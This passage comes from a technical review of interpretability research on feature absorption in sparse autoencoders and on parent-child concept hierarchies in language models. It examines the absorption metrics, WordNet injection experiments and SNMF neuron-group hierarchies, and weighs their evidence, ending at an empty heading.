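In the earlier toy network, Reader A measures the component along $\mathbf{p}$, and Reader B uses a separate detector for each child. Without absorption, ablating latents tells the two readers apart as well as ablating directions does. As $\delta$ rises, the difference between the readers disappears. The table gives their outputs on a child input, where both output 1 before the ablation.

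| $\delta$ | Parent latent ablated: A | Parent latent ablated: B | Child latent ablated: A | Child latent ablated: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Even if the network uses Reader A, an experimenter could conclude from the results in the last row that it ignores the parent and uses only the children.

The projection experiment on "short" avoids this problem by splitting the child latent's contribution into its two parts. If the probe direction is close to $\mathbf{p}$, the four read-outs from the earlier example would respond as follows.

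| Read-out | Whole child latent ablated | Only the $\mathbf{r}$ part ablated | Only the $\mathbf{p}$ part ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reader B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Larger of the two | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Smaller of the two | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Chanin and colleagues observed a large drop in the first case and none in the second. This rules out Reader B and the "smaller" read-out for this word, and supports the claim that later layers read a direction shared by many S-words. The model might also be able to get the letter from the word's identity, as in the "larger" read-out, and ablating only the probe component would test that.

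### The absorption rate

To measure absorption across dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues looked for tokens on which the probe is correct but none of the letter's main latents fires. For each such token, they estimated every latent's ablation effect by averaging slopes, as in Marks and colleagues' slower method. They took the latent with the largest effect and counted the token as absorbed if that effect exceeded the next largest by at least 1.0 and the latent's cosine similarity with the probe was above 0.025. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number the probe classifies correctly.

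They found absorption in every dictionary they tested. The rate was higher in wider dictionaries and in those with a lower L0, but showed no clear pattern by layer. They expect the measured rate is an underestimate, because it leaves out tokens on which several latents share the absorption or the main latent fires weakly.

The rate does not include the projection step, so it provides the kind of evidence in the first column of the table above, where all four read-outs agree. The cosine threshold adds little, because roughly one random direction in nine would pass it. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, the cosine between random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.021. Chanin and colleagues use the threshold mainly to filter out obviously unrelated latents, and report that most absorbing latents have a cosine between 0.05 and 0.15. The rate shows that narrow latents often affect spelling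 where the main latent doesn't fire, but the evidence that the S direction is responsible comes from the projection experiment on one word.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports absorption rates by dictionary width and sparsity, using a criterion that doesn't involve ablation. In Top-K dictionaries with 65,000 latents for a Gemma model, 22 to 32% of tokens were absorbed at an L0 of 20 to 40. No Top-K dictionary exceeded 2.4% at an L0 of 160 or more. The next table shows how the relation between letters and their parts changes. Here a child latent is one with at least half of its firings inside the letter.

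| Top-K dictionary | Parent latent fires when a child latent does | Letter's tokens on which only a child latent fires | Precision of the parent latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 latents, L0 of 40 | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| 65,000 latents, L0 of 40 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| 65,000 latents, L0 of 160 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| 65,000 latents, L0 of 640 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.16 |

The average activation coverage, shown in the first column of numbers, rises from 0.41 to 0.99 at a width of 65,000 as L0 increases, even though the network and its spelling knowledge stay the same. A search for post-hoc links with a coverage threshold of 0.9 would miss the typical pair in the second row and find it in the third. The coverage of 0.99 in the last row means little, because that parent latent fires on at least half of the tokens for about nine different letters.

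A low absorption rate is not always a good sign either, because a dictionary may have no latent that represents the letter well. ReLU dictionaries never exceeded 7.8% absorption, but in those with an L0 below about 50, the main latents fired on only 9 to 70% of the letter's tokens, and no other latent took over on the rest.

### Later versions without ablation

Because the measure relies on ablation, it only works in layers before the model moves information about the letter to the position where it answers. In Gemma-2-2B, attention moves this information around layer 18, and editing the word's own position after that has almost no effect. Ablation is also slow and needs a prompt that makes the model perform the task. Chanin and colleagues suggested instead measuring how much of the probe direction a latent contributes.

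Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, adopted this idea for a benchmark that covers over 200 dictionaries of seven types. Their manual inspection had also found many cases of partial and shared absorption that the original measure missed. If $\mathbf{w}$ is the probe direction and $f_i$ and $\mathbf{d}_i$ are the activation and decoder direction of latent $i$, the score for a token is

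$$\frac{\sum_{i\in\text{absorbing}} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{w}}{\sum_{i\in\text{absorbing}} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{w} + \sum_{i\in\text{main}} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{w}} .$$

The score is 0 if the main latents account for the whole component of the activation along $\mathbf{w}$. In the algebra above, with $\mathbf{w}=\mathbf{p}$, the child latent contributes $\delta$ and the parent latent contributes $1-\delta$, so the score is $\delta$.

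The score no longer uses the network's output, so the networks containing readers A and B, which receive the same activations, would get the same score. The original measure at least required a latent to affect spelling, whereas this one shows only how the dictionary splits a direction that a probe can detect.

The score also depends heavily on the thresholds. Under the settings listed by Karvonen and colleagues, any active latent with a positive projection counts as absorbing. If the main latents supply 8 units of the probe direction and 40 unrelated latents supply 0.05 each, the score is $2/10 = 0.2$ even though there is no real absorption.

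*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses stricter rules and reports two scores. The mean score is a fraction like the one above, but with at most three absorbing latents, each with a cosine of at least 0.1. The full score counts tokens on which the main latents don't fire and one other latent supplies at least 40% of the direction. For a published Mistral-7B dictionary, the mean score was 66.1% and the full score was 17.0%. For a Top-K dictionary on GPT-2 with an L0 of 60, the mean score was lower than the full score, at 11.6% against 22.0%. The cosine limit of 0.1 may contribute to the reversal, since it excludes about half of the range that Chanin and colleagues found typical for absorbing latents.

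The effect of sparsity is also less consistent than it first appeared. In the same GPT-2 comparison, full absorption in BatchTopK dictionaries, a variant of Top-K, rose from 14.8% at an L0 of 60 to 28.1% at an L0 of 240, whereas in Gemma it fell as L0 rose.

The comparison then extended the measure from letters to ten families of words, including animals, months and colors. Full absorption in the Top-K and BatchTopK dictionaries was between 21% and 30%, so the problem isn't specific to spelling. But these scores aren't based on ablations, and some varied widely between random seeds.

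First-letter absorption remains a common test for new dictionaries. *SAEBench* includes it, *Feature Hedging* (2025) reports it, and Cao and colleagues use it for dictionaries with a built-in hierarchy. Scores for such dictionaries range from the best in *SAEBench* to often the worst in the GPT-2 comparison. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, calls *SAEBench* the de facto standard and finds serious faults in two of its other measures. Chanin doesn't audit absorption, reasoning that it diagnoses one specific failure and doesn't measure general quality.

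### Absorbing latents that are not children

The algebra assumes that the child always implies the parent. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 7,067 absorbing latents from 31 dictionaries and found that about half of the tokens on which these latents fire don't start with the corresponding letter. In one dictionary, the main S latent missed 682 test tokens. Other latents absorbed 486 of them, and a single latent absorbed 306. That latent fires on the letters "st" anywhere in a token, including "isStatic" and "RestController". Only 56% of its tokens start with S, so "starts with S" and "contains st" overlap, but neither is a special case of the other.

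Zhang and colleagues also report that none of the absorbing latents lies inside its parent latent, meaning that none has at least 70% of its firings on tokens where the parent also fires. This is weaker evidence, because an absorbing latent by definition fires where the parent doesn't. The tokens outside the letter are more informative, and show that a researcher can't assume that a latent represents a child of the parent latent it replaces.

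The encoder also behaves differently from the algebra, in which full absorption reduces the parent latent's input to exactly zero. In the Top-K dictionaries with $k=20$, the parent latent's input was positive on 85 to 96% of the tokens on which only a child latent fired, compared with 2 to 12% for a random latent. The parent latent had detected the letter, but its input was too small to be among the $k$ largest.

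A parent latent can fail to fire for reasons other than absorption. The main latents for B and M often failed to fire on Indonesian verbs with the prefixes *ber-* and *meN-*. Of the 327 such tokens that the probe classified correctly but the main latents missed, other latents absorbed only 7. Zhang and colleagues attribute the other misses to the model's weak encoding of the tokens' first letter.

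### Searching for absorption through shared effects

All these measures need labels, such as the correct first letter of each token. An experiment on Gemma-2-2B tested a way to find absorption without labels, by looking for pairs of latents that never fire together but have similar effects on a later dictionary. The main S latent and the "short" latent should be such a pair, since both write the S direction but don't fire on the same token.

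In the simplest version of the theory, the main latent writes $\mathbf{p}$ and the "short" latent writes $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{r}$. The later dictionary has no absorption, so one of its latents reads $\mathbf{p}$ and another reads $\mathbf{r}$. Ablating the main latent lowers only the latent that reads $\mathbf{p}$, while ablating the "short" latent lowers both. Written as vectors, these effects are $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and their cosine similarity is 0.71.

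The test fails if the later dictionary has the same absorption as the first, because ablating the "short" latent then switches off only the later "short" latent, and ablating the main latent switches off only the later main latent. The effects are $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, with a cosine of 0. The later dictionary therefore has to divide the features differently. But it should be close to the first, ideally at the same layer with a different random seed, so that the network's processing of the features doesn't obscure the comparison.

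The experiment used two Gemma Scope dictionaries. It ablated each latent in the earlier one, recorded the effect on every latent in the later one, and compared these effect vectors for pairs of latents that had not fired together in about a million prompts. The strongest individual effects mostly connected latents with related meanings, which served as a basic check.

The similarity scores did not identify absorption, however. The distribution had no second peak at high cosines, where absorbed pairs should have formed a separate group. Pairs that looked like absorption appeared at both the high and the low end. Some high-scoring pairs seemed unrelated, and others did fire together on a newly written prompt. A language model could help find pairs that fire together by writing a prompt that should activate both latents, such as one containing "elephant" for "starts with e" and "related to pachyderms".

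More prompts would not help with pairs of single-word latents. Latents for "Barack" and "Obama" never fire on the same token and have similar effects, but neither is the other's parent. Siblings are also hard to distinguish from a parent and child. If the "dog" and "cat" latents have both absorbed "animal", their effects on later latents for animal, dog and cat are $(1,1,0)$ and $(1,0,1)$. The cosine between these effects is 0.5, compared with 0.71 for a parent and child, and noise could easily hide that difference.

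Even a successful version would provide little evidence about how the network uses the hierarchy. Because the residual stream carries edits forward, removing $\mathbf{p}$ at one layer lowers a later latent that reads $\mathbf{p}$ even if none of the layers in between uses that direction. Testing whether the network itself reads $\mathbf{p}$ would require measuring what those layers add to the residual stream, or the final logits, as in the experiment on "short".

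## Injecting parent and child directions for WordNet families

None of the experiments described so far compared the effects of injecting a parent direction and a child direction into the same model. Zhang made this comparison in *HiPACE*, a separate study from the one by Zhang and colleagues in the previous section. The model was Pythia-160m, a small language model with 12 layers. Each family consisted of a parent noun from WordNet and its children, for example "fruit" with "apple", "banana" and "pear". The two directions shifted the output by the same amount to four decimal places, which is hard to interpret without a model of how a family's directions are related.

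### The family model and its threshold

In Zhang's model, a family has a parent direction $\mathbf{v}$ and one residual $\mathbf{r}_i$ per child, all of length 1 and perpendicular to one another. The vector for child $i$ is

$$\mathbf{u}_i = \mathbf{v} + \alpha\,\mathbf{r}_i ,$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much the children differ. When $k$ children are active at once, their vectors add up to $\mathbf{x} = k\mathbf{v} + \alpha\sum_i \mathbf{r}_i$.

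A dictionary could represent this activation with one latent per child. The reconstruction is then perfect and $k$ latents fire. It could also use a single latent for $\mathbf{v}$, which fires with strength $k$ and misses the residuals, whose squared length is $\alpha^2 k$. If the cost is the squared error plus $\lambda$ for each latent that fires, then

$$J_{\text{child}} = \lambda k, \qquad J_{\text{parent}} = \alpha^2 k + \lambda .$$

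The shared latent is cheaper when $\lambda(k-1)$ exceeds $\alpha^2 k$, so the threshold is

$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

For $\alpha = 0.5$ and three active children, it is $0.25 \times 3/2 = 0.375$.

| $\lambda$ | Cost with child latents | Cost with a shared latent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.90 | 1.05 |
| 0.375 | 1.125 | 1.125 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.25 |

With only one active child, the costs are $\lambda$ and $\alpha^2 + \lambda$, so the shared latent is never cheaper.

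Zhang uses "absorption" for the case where the shared latent dominates. This is nearly the opposite of Chanin and colleagues' definition, in which the child latents take over the parent direction.

The theorem compares only two dictionaries. Its objective depends on how many latents fire, not on how many the dictionary contains, so a dictionary with $\mathbf{v}$ and all the $\mathbf{u}_i$ could use whichever code gives the lower objective for each input. The child latents may therefore remain even past the threshold.

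In simulations with 30 combinations of family size and $\alpha$, the switch happened within 6% of the predicted $\lambda$. But these simulations applied the same two formulas to random inputs, so they mainly confirm that the most common value of $k$ can stand in for its whole distribution. The dictionaries Zhang trained are a better test, and they switched at about the predicted sparsity in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, which all had families of 16 children, the dictionaries kept a parent latent alongside latents for the residuals.

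### Two measures of Pythia's dictionaries

Zhang then looked for the predicted pattern in public Top-K dictionaries for Pythia-160m. Zhang estimated each family's threshold as $\hat\alpha^2 K/(K-1)$, where $K$ is the number of children in the family and $\hat\alpha^2$ measures how much their activations vary apart from the shared direction. This estimate uses family size in place of $k$, the number of children active at once. Each test sentence named a single child, so $k$ was 1, and the theory gives no threshold for that case.

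The preregistered measure scored individual latents. For each of 50 families, Zhang recorded which latent fired most strongly on each sentence, then calculated the share of sentences that had the most common top latent. Families with a low threshold should be more likely to use a shared latent, so this share should correlate negatively with the threshold. Zhang had required a correlation of −0.6 or below for success, but the result was +0.41.

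Family size explains much of this failure. Even if every child has its own strongest latent, the most common latent is still strongest on $1/K$ of the sentences, which is 0.25 in a family of four and 0.10 in a family of ten. The factor $K/(K-1)$ also falls, from 1.33 to 1.11. Both quantities are therefore lower in larger families, which produces a positive correlation. After Zhang subtracted the $1/K$ baseline, the correlation was close to zero, which no longer contradicts the prediction but does not support it either.

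A replication on MLP dictionaries also failed, with correlations of +0.12 for Pythia-160m and +0.49 for Pythia-410m. Zhang attributes these correlations to family size too, but the paper also reports that controlling for $K$ changed them by at most 0.05, which would leave most of the 0.49 unexplained.

After the preregistered measure failed, Zhang developed another one based on decoder directions:

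$$\text{gap} = s_{\text{parent}} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j} s_{\text{child},j}.$$

Each score $s$ measures how similar a direction in the model's activations is to the dictionary's decoder directions. A high gap means that the dictionary matches the family's shared direction better than it matches the individual children. At layer 6, the shared direction is the family's average activation. At layer 11, it is the first principal component of the centred activations, meaning the direction along which they vary most. (If Zhang centred them on the family's own average, $\mathbf{v}$ would cancel, and this component would distinguish the children instead of representing their parent.)

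Zhang chose these directions using the 50 original families, then applied the same procedure unchanged to new families with different parents. The table shows the correlation between the gap and the estimated threshold, controlling for $K$.

| Layer | Original families | New families | Number of new families | Random-sibling $p$, new families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.681 | −0.605 | 75 | 0.002 |
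| 11 | −0.933 | −0.914 | 41 | 0.002 |

For the last column, Zhang recomputed the correlation after replacing each family's children with children from other families, keeping $K$ the same where possible. None of the 500 random regroupings matched the real result, which gives the lowest possible $p$-value, 1/501. The test can fail, since it did not distinguish the family average at layer 11 from its random regroupings ($p = 0.108$).

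The pattern replicates on new families, but a dictionary could produce it without any family crossing the threshold. If every family has one latent per child and no parent latent, and each score is the cosine with the closest decoder direction, then every child scores 1 and $\mathbf{v}$ scores $1/\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$. The gap is −0.02 for $\alpha=0.2$, −0.11 for $\alpha=0.5$ and −0.29 for $\alpha=1$. It falls as the threshold rises, as predicted, even though no family has a shared latent.

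Random siblings also differ from real ones in more than their category. Real siblings tend to be similar words that occur in similar texts, and Nava and Wyart showed that co-occurrence alone can give word vectors a hierarchical geometry. A stricter comparison would use words that resemble each other but have different parents. For this purpose, Rodriguez and colleagues chose negative examples by similarity in their property experiments. Zhang acknowledges that the random groups were not matched for lexical similarity, word frequency or depth in the hierarchy.

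### The injections

The dictionary measurements don't involve the layers after the dictionary. To test those layers, Zhang added directions to the residual stream at layer 6 and measured the true parent's logit margin over the alternatives. The table gives the median change in this margin at a strength of 1.0.

| Intervention | Median shift in the parent's logit margin |
|---|---|
| Parent direction injected | +0.0523 |
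| Child direction injected | +0.0523 |
| Parent direction injected with its sign flipped | −0.0474 |
| Random direction injected | −0.0003 |
| Orthogonal random direction injected | −0.0009 |
| Parent direction ablated | −0.0086 |

A shift of 0.0523 makes the parent about 5% more probable relative to the alternatives, since $e^{0.0523} \approx 1.05$. The positive median shows the parent direction raised the margin more often than it lowered it. Flipping the sign reverses the effect, so the increase isn't a general result of disturbing the network.

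The median effect of the random controls doesn't show whether 0.0523 is unusually large. A random direction should raise the margin about as often as it lowers it, so the median would be near zero even if individual random directions shifted the margin by 0.05. The spread of the random effects would allow the comparison, but the table doesn't include it. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by reporting each effect in standard deviations of the random effects.

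### Why equal shifts point only to the family subspace

The family subspace is the span of $\mathbf{v}$ and the residuals. The parent and child directions both lie in it, so the injections show that moving the activation within this subspace can raise the parent's logit, but not which direction is responsible.

For a small edit $\mathbf{d}$, the shift is approximately $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d}$, where $\mathbf{w}$ describes how strongly the margin responds to each direction. If the parent and child edits have equal effects, then

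$$\mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{d}_{\text{parent}} - \mathbf{d}_{\text{child}}) = 0 .$$

Many different read-outs satisfy this single equation. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) proves a general version of this. If later layers are insensitive to some direction, adding it to a steering vector leaves the output unchanged to a first approximation, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect.

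Their experiments support the weaker claim that two vectors can have nearly the same effect on one measured property while affecting the rest of the output differently. Adding a random perpendicular vector barely changed how classifiers scored two models' text for traits such as politeness, but in Qwen2.5-3B it changed the logits about as much as the original steering did.

The family model shows what equal shifts would mean if the parent's logit depended on $\mathbf{v}$ alone. Scaled to length 1, the child direction is $(\mathbf{v}+\alpha\mathbf{r})/\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$, and its cosine with $\mathbf{v}$ is $1/\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$. For $\alpha = 0.5$ this is 0.89, so the child direction should produce 89% of the parent's shift, or 0.0468. The measured shift was 0.0523. To make up the difference, the read-out would also have to respond to the residual, about 24% as strongly as to $\mathbf{v}$:

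$$0.894\,w_v + 0.447\,w_r = w_v \quad\Rightarrow\quad w_r \approx 0.24\,w_v .$$

If Zhang did not scale the vectors, the child vector $\mathbf{v}+0.5\,\mathbf{r}$ has the same component along the parent direction $\mathbf{v}$ as $\mathbf{v}$ itself, so a read-out along $\mathbf{v}$ alone would instead produce equal shifts. The paper does not report how Zhang built or scaled the injected vectors, so the result could count for or against such a read-out.

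### Equality to four decimal places

Such close agreement would be surprising for two different vectors. Even the two random controls differ by 0.0006. Flipping the sign makes the effect 9% smaller, so the response is not perfectly linear, and two vectors with the same linear effect would probably still differ slightly in their full effect. If both vectors had length 1 and the network responded only to the component along $\mathbf{v}$, the shifts would round to the same four decimals only for $\alpha$ below about 0.06, when the children are almost identical to the parent.

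One possible explanation is that the parent vector was the average of the child vectors. In a linear network, the average effect of the children then equals the effect of their average, whatever the network reads:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_i \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{u}_i = \mathbf{w}\cdot\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_i\mathbf{u}_i\Big).$$

If Zhang averaged over children before taking the median over families, near-equality would follow from arithmetic and provide no evidence about the read-out, although the slight nonlinearity would still make an exact match unlikely.

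The two vectors may also have been the same. If Zhang injected the decoder direction closest to each concept, one latent could have been the closest match for both parent and child. Alternatively, the medians may coincide even though the parent and child effects differ within families.

Reporting the cosine between the injected vectors would rule out some of these explanations. Comparing the probabilities of two children of the same parent would also help, because injecting an "apple" direction should make "apple" more probable relative to "banana", whereas injecting a "fruit" direction should not.

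*Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (Leckie, Todd and Foster, 2026) compared two ways of building a category direction by steering models toward a new category while they listed animals. One vector averaged directions for the category's members, and the other used a label such as "water". Both had length 1. In Gemma-2-9B, the member vector made the next animal come from the target category in up to 68% of cases, at layer 40, and the label vector in up to 45%, at layer 32. The member vector may have had an advantage because the test counted members, but the comparison shows that we can't assume the two directions have equal effects.

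### Separating the parent from the child

Zhang calls for orthogonalized parent-against-child injections, with confidence intervals across families. The experimenter would remove the parent component from the child direction and scale the rest to length 1:

$$\hat{\mathbf{r}}_i = \frac{\mathbf{u}_i - (\mathbf{u}_i\cdot\mathbf{v})\,\mathbf{v}}{\lVert \mathbf{u}_i - (\mathbf{u}_i\cdot\mathbf{v})\,\mathbf{v}\rVert}.$$

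Injecting $\mathbf{v}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{r}}_i$ separately at the same strength would show how much each contributes. The table gives the predicted effects for $\alpha=0.5$, in arbitrary units.

| What the parent's logit depends on | $\mathbf{v}$ injected | $\hat{\mathbf{r}}_i$ injected | Child direction of length 1 injected |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathbf{v}$ only | 1 | 0 | 0.89 |
| $\mathbf{r}_i$ only | 0 | 1 | 0.45 |
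| Both equally | 1 | 1 | 1.34 |
| $\mathbf{v}$, and $\mathbf{r}_i$ 24% as strongly | 1 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

The first and last rows are hard to tell apart with the original child direction if its scaling is unknown, but $\hat{\mathbf{r}}_i$ separates them.

The experimenter has to remove the parent direction from the child directions, not the child directions from the parent. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) isolates each factor by removing the part of its vector that lies in the span of the other factors' vectors, then scaling the remainder to length 1. This would distort a parent direction, because most of it lies in the span of its children's vectors. With eight children and $\alpha=0.5$, only 17% of the length of $\mathbf{v}$ would remain. After scaling, the remainder would have a cosine of 0.17 with $\mathbf{v}$ and −0.35 with every residual,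 so it would be perpendicular to every child vector and no longer represent what the children share.

Kocielnik and colleagues used this kind of test in a study of risk-taking. They built steering vectors from instructions to take or avoid risks in card and balloon games, and these vectors seemed to change both a model's behavior and its answers to questionnaires. Removing twelve directions for superficial cues, such as a preference for larger numbers, left only 32% of the effect on behavior, while removing the directions that affected questionnaire answers left 97% of it. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) also found that removing a single component consistently weakened steering vectors.

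Kocielnik and colleagues also found that removing related directions one at a time can be misleading. Vectors built from descriptions of risk-taking people kept 72% of their effect on questionnaire answers when the team removed other groups of related vectors individually, but only 7% when it removed them all. A parent direction in a WordNet family might similarly keep most of its effect when any one child direction is removed, but lose it when all of them are.

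Even an effect of $\hat{\mathbf{r}}_i$ alone would have two explanations. The output could depend directly on the child residual, or a later layer could respond to "apple" by adding the "fruit" direction $\mathbf{v}$. An experimenter could distinguish these by injecting $\hat{\mathbf{r}}_i$ while removing $\mathbf{v}$ from the activations at every later layer. Kocielnik and colleagues made a similar comparison. Vectors built from a model's own choices kept 92% of their effect on behavior when the team removed another group's directions from the vectors before injecting them, but only 40% when it removed those directions from the model's activations throughout the run.

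### The small ablation effect and the single model

Ablating the parent direction lowered the margin by 0.0086, about a sixth of the injection's effect of 0.0523. The network may normally get the parent from elsewhere, or the injection may have been much larger than the component already present. Interpreting the ablation therefore requires knowing the size of that natural component. If the response is linear and the prompts contained about 0.16 units of the parent direction, removing it would lower the margin by $0.16\times0.0523 \approx 0.0084$, close to the measured value. If they contained a full unit, a read-out along $\mathbf{v}$ would predict a drop of 0.0523, and the much smaller measured drop would be evidence against such a read-out. Zhang claims only that the injected directions are sufficient to change the output, and leaves open whether the model needs them on ordinary prompts.

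The injections also involve only one small model, Pythia-160m. In *Pythia* (2023), it correctly predicted the last word of 37% of the passages in LAMBADA, a reading test, compared with 68% for the 12-billion-parameter version. Larger models may use categories differently, but not necessarily more. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) taught Pythia models a hierarchy of invented words and tested whether they extended a property from one word to its sibling. With the same training data, this tendency was generally weaker in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters. But Pythia-160m couldn't copy a property from its prompt onto the same word when the word reappeared, so Sobotka and colleagues used 1-billion-parameter models to study reasoning about new properties in context.

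Zhang plans to apply the dictionary measurement to Pythia-410m next. Adding orthogonalized injections would take little extra compute, since the whole original study took less than two hours on a single GPU.

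## Hierarchies built afterward from neuron groups and from dictionary latents

Zhang's injections used families from WordNet, but researchers can also derive a post-hoc hierarchy from the network itself. One method groups neurons that are active together, then combines those groups into larger ones. Another splits a dictionary's latents into parts that many latents share. In both cases the researchers also edited the model, whereas some other post-hoc trees serve only as baselines for dictionaries with a built-in hierarchy.

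### Factoring neuron activations twice

Each neuron in an MLP layer adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, look for groups of neurons that tend to be active together. They record the activations in a matrix $A$, with one row per neuron and one column per token, and factor it:

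$$A \approx Z_0 Y_0, \qquad Y_0 \geq 0 .$$

Each column of $Z_0$ is a feature, here a weighted group of neurons. $Y_0$ lists how much of each feature is present on each token. The method is called semi-nonnegative matrix factorization (SNMF) because only $Y_0$ must be nonnegative. The algorithm updates the two matrices in turn and usually keeps only the largest 1% of the entries in each column of $Z_0$, so that each feature involves few neurons.

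Shafran and colleagues get parent features by factoring the features into a smaller set, $Z_0 \approx Z_1 Y_1$ with $Y_1 \geq 0$, and then fine-tuning all the matrices together. On sentences about units of time, repeated factoring in GPT-2 Small merged features for single days into broader ones such as "weekend", then merged those into "day of the week".

A larger test used 500 lower-level and 200 upper-level features. A lower-level feature counts as a child if it accounts for at least 2.5% of the parent's column mass, which is the parent's total weight over the 500 features. An even distribution would give each feature 0.2%. A parent can have at most 40 children under this rule.

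The 873 sentences in this test came from 50 nouns and related concepts in ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. The relations were like "a tire is part of a car". A tire isn't a kind of car, so many of the resulting links may not be parent-child pairs, where one feature implies the other.

### Steering and coverage

Shafran and colleagues first tested 100 features per layer, one at a time. They added each feature while the model continued the words "I think that", and GPT-4o-mini rated the texts from 0 to 2 for fluency and for how well they expressed the feature's concept. They kept each feature's best score over seven strengths and both signs.

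SNMF features scored higher than sparse autoencoder latents at every tested layer of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They often matched or beat a supervised method that subtracts the average activation on neutral sentences from the average on sentences about the concept. The scores were still low, with SNMF's average combined score in Llama ranging from 0.10 at layer 0 to 0.45 at layer 23, out of a possible 2. These results show that some neuron groups can change the output, but the tests didn't involve parent-child pairs.

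In the coverage test, Shafran and colleagues took every parent with at least two children and added the parent and each child separately on 20 prompts. They listed the 50 tokens whose logits the parent raised most and the 10 that each child raised most. Coverage here is the share of the children's combined tokens that also appear in the parent's list, not the activation coverage defined earlier. For the baseline, they paired each parent with as many random lower-level features as it had children.

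| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B, children | Llama-3.1-8B, random | Gemma-2-2B, children | Gemma-2-2B, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.46 ± 0.20 | 0.05 ± 0.09 | 0.37 ± 0.18 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Diversity (1 minus the overlap between children's tokens) | 0.99 ± 0.04 | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 0.99 ± 0.03 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Average coverage per child | 0.47 ± 0.20 | 0.05 ± 0.09 | 0.38 ± 0.18 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |

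The results cover 93 parents in Llama and 67 in Gemma. Shafran and colleagues conclude that the hierarchies are systematic properties of the MLP's activation space and not artifacts of the factorization.

The last row adds little to the first. It is meant to check that the coverage doesn't come from a single child, but the two measures are always equal when the children's lists don't overlap. For example, if a parent covers all ten of one child's tokens and none of another's, both measures are 0.5.

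The diversity scores are also less favorable than they look, because although children specialize, siblings share hardly more top tokens than random features do. The parent therefore mostly covers tokens that only one of its children promotes. Any effect the children share must lie mainly outside their top ten tokens.

### How much follows from linearity

A parent could cover its children's tokens simply because it is a sum of those children. When $Y_1$ is fixed, the standard SNMF update for the parents is

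$$Z_1 = Z_0 Y_1^\top \left(Y_1 Y_1^\top + \lambda I\right)^{-1},$$

where $\lambda$ is a small constant. Every parent is then a linear combination of lower-level features. If no two parents share a child, the weights are all positive and the parent is a weighted sum of its children, $\mathbf{z}_p = \sum_c w_c\,\mathbf{z}_c$. (Shared children can make some weights negative, and the later fine-tuning can move the parent away from the exact sum.)

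If the later layers respond linearly, the parent's effect on the logits is the sum of its children's effects, weighted as in the parent itself, as with the averaged vectors considered for Zhang's injections. This holds even when the children are unrelated. If one feature raises the logit for "wheel" by 4 and another raises the logit for "violin" by 4, their average raises both logits by 2 and so covers both features.

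The coverage that linearity alone would produce depends on how concentrated each child's effects are. If each child raises only its own ten tokens, by equal amounts, the average of up to five unrelated children has a coverage of 1, because all their tokens fit into the parent's top 50. If each child's logit changes are independent and normally distributed over 128,000 tokens, the expected coverage is about 0.23 for two children and 0.04 for five. Real features probably fall between these cases, so linearity could account for much or all of the measured coverages of 0.46 and 0.37.

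The random baseline can't settle this, because the random features aren't part of the parent's sum. A better baseline would build artificial parents by summing random lower-level features with the same weights. One could also leave one child out of each parent's sum and test whether the parent still promotes that child's tokens. Coverage would then be near zero if the children were unrelated, but a component shared by all of them would still have an effect.

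The objection also depends on the network responding roughly linearly, which is a good approximation for small edits. Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, changed single MLP neurons and measured the probability of the correct answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, 95% of the sampled neurons had a nearly linear effect within a limited range. When they changed 4,096 neurons at once in Llama2-7B, the predicted and actual effects still had a correlation of at least 0.7. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that a linear approximation of a single transformer layer has an error of about 5% under small changes.

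Larger or combined edits can interact. If a network multiplies two quantities $a$ and $b$, as attention does, then raising them by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ changes the product by

$$a\,\delta_2 + b\,\delta_1 + \delta_1\delta_2 .$$

The last term appears only when both edits are present, as *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) points out.

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how much such interactions matter for dictionary latents. They removed subsets of the 16 most active latents and predicted how the subsets would rank by their effect on the output. Predictions that only added up individual effects had an average rank correlation of 0.98 with the true order. For combined steering on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, the correlation was only 0.59, and it rose to 0.78 when the predictions included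 interactions between pairs. The linearity objection is therefore strongest for gentle steering, and the artificial-parent baseline would be needed to measure how much of the coverage it explains.

### The weekday neurons

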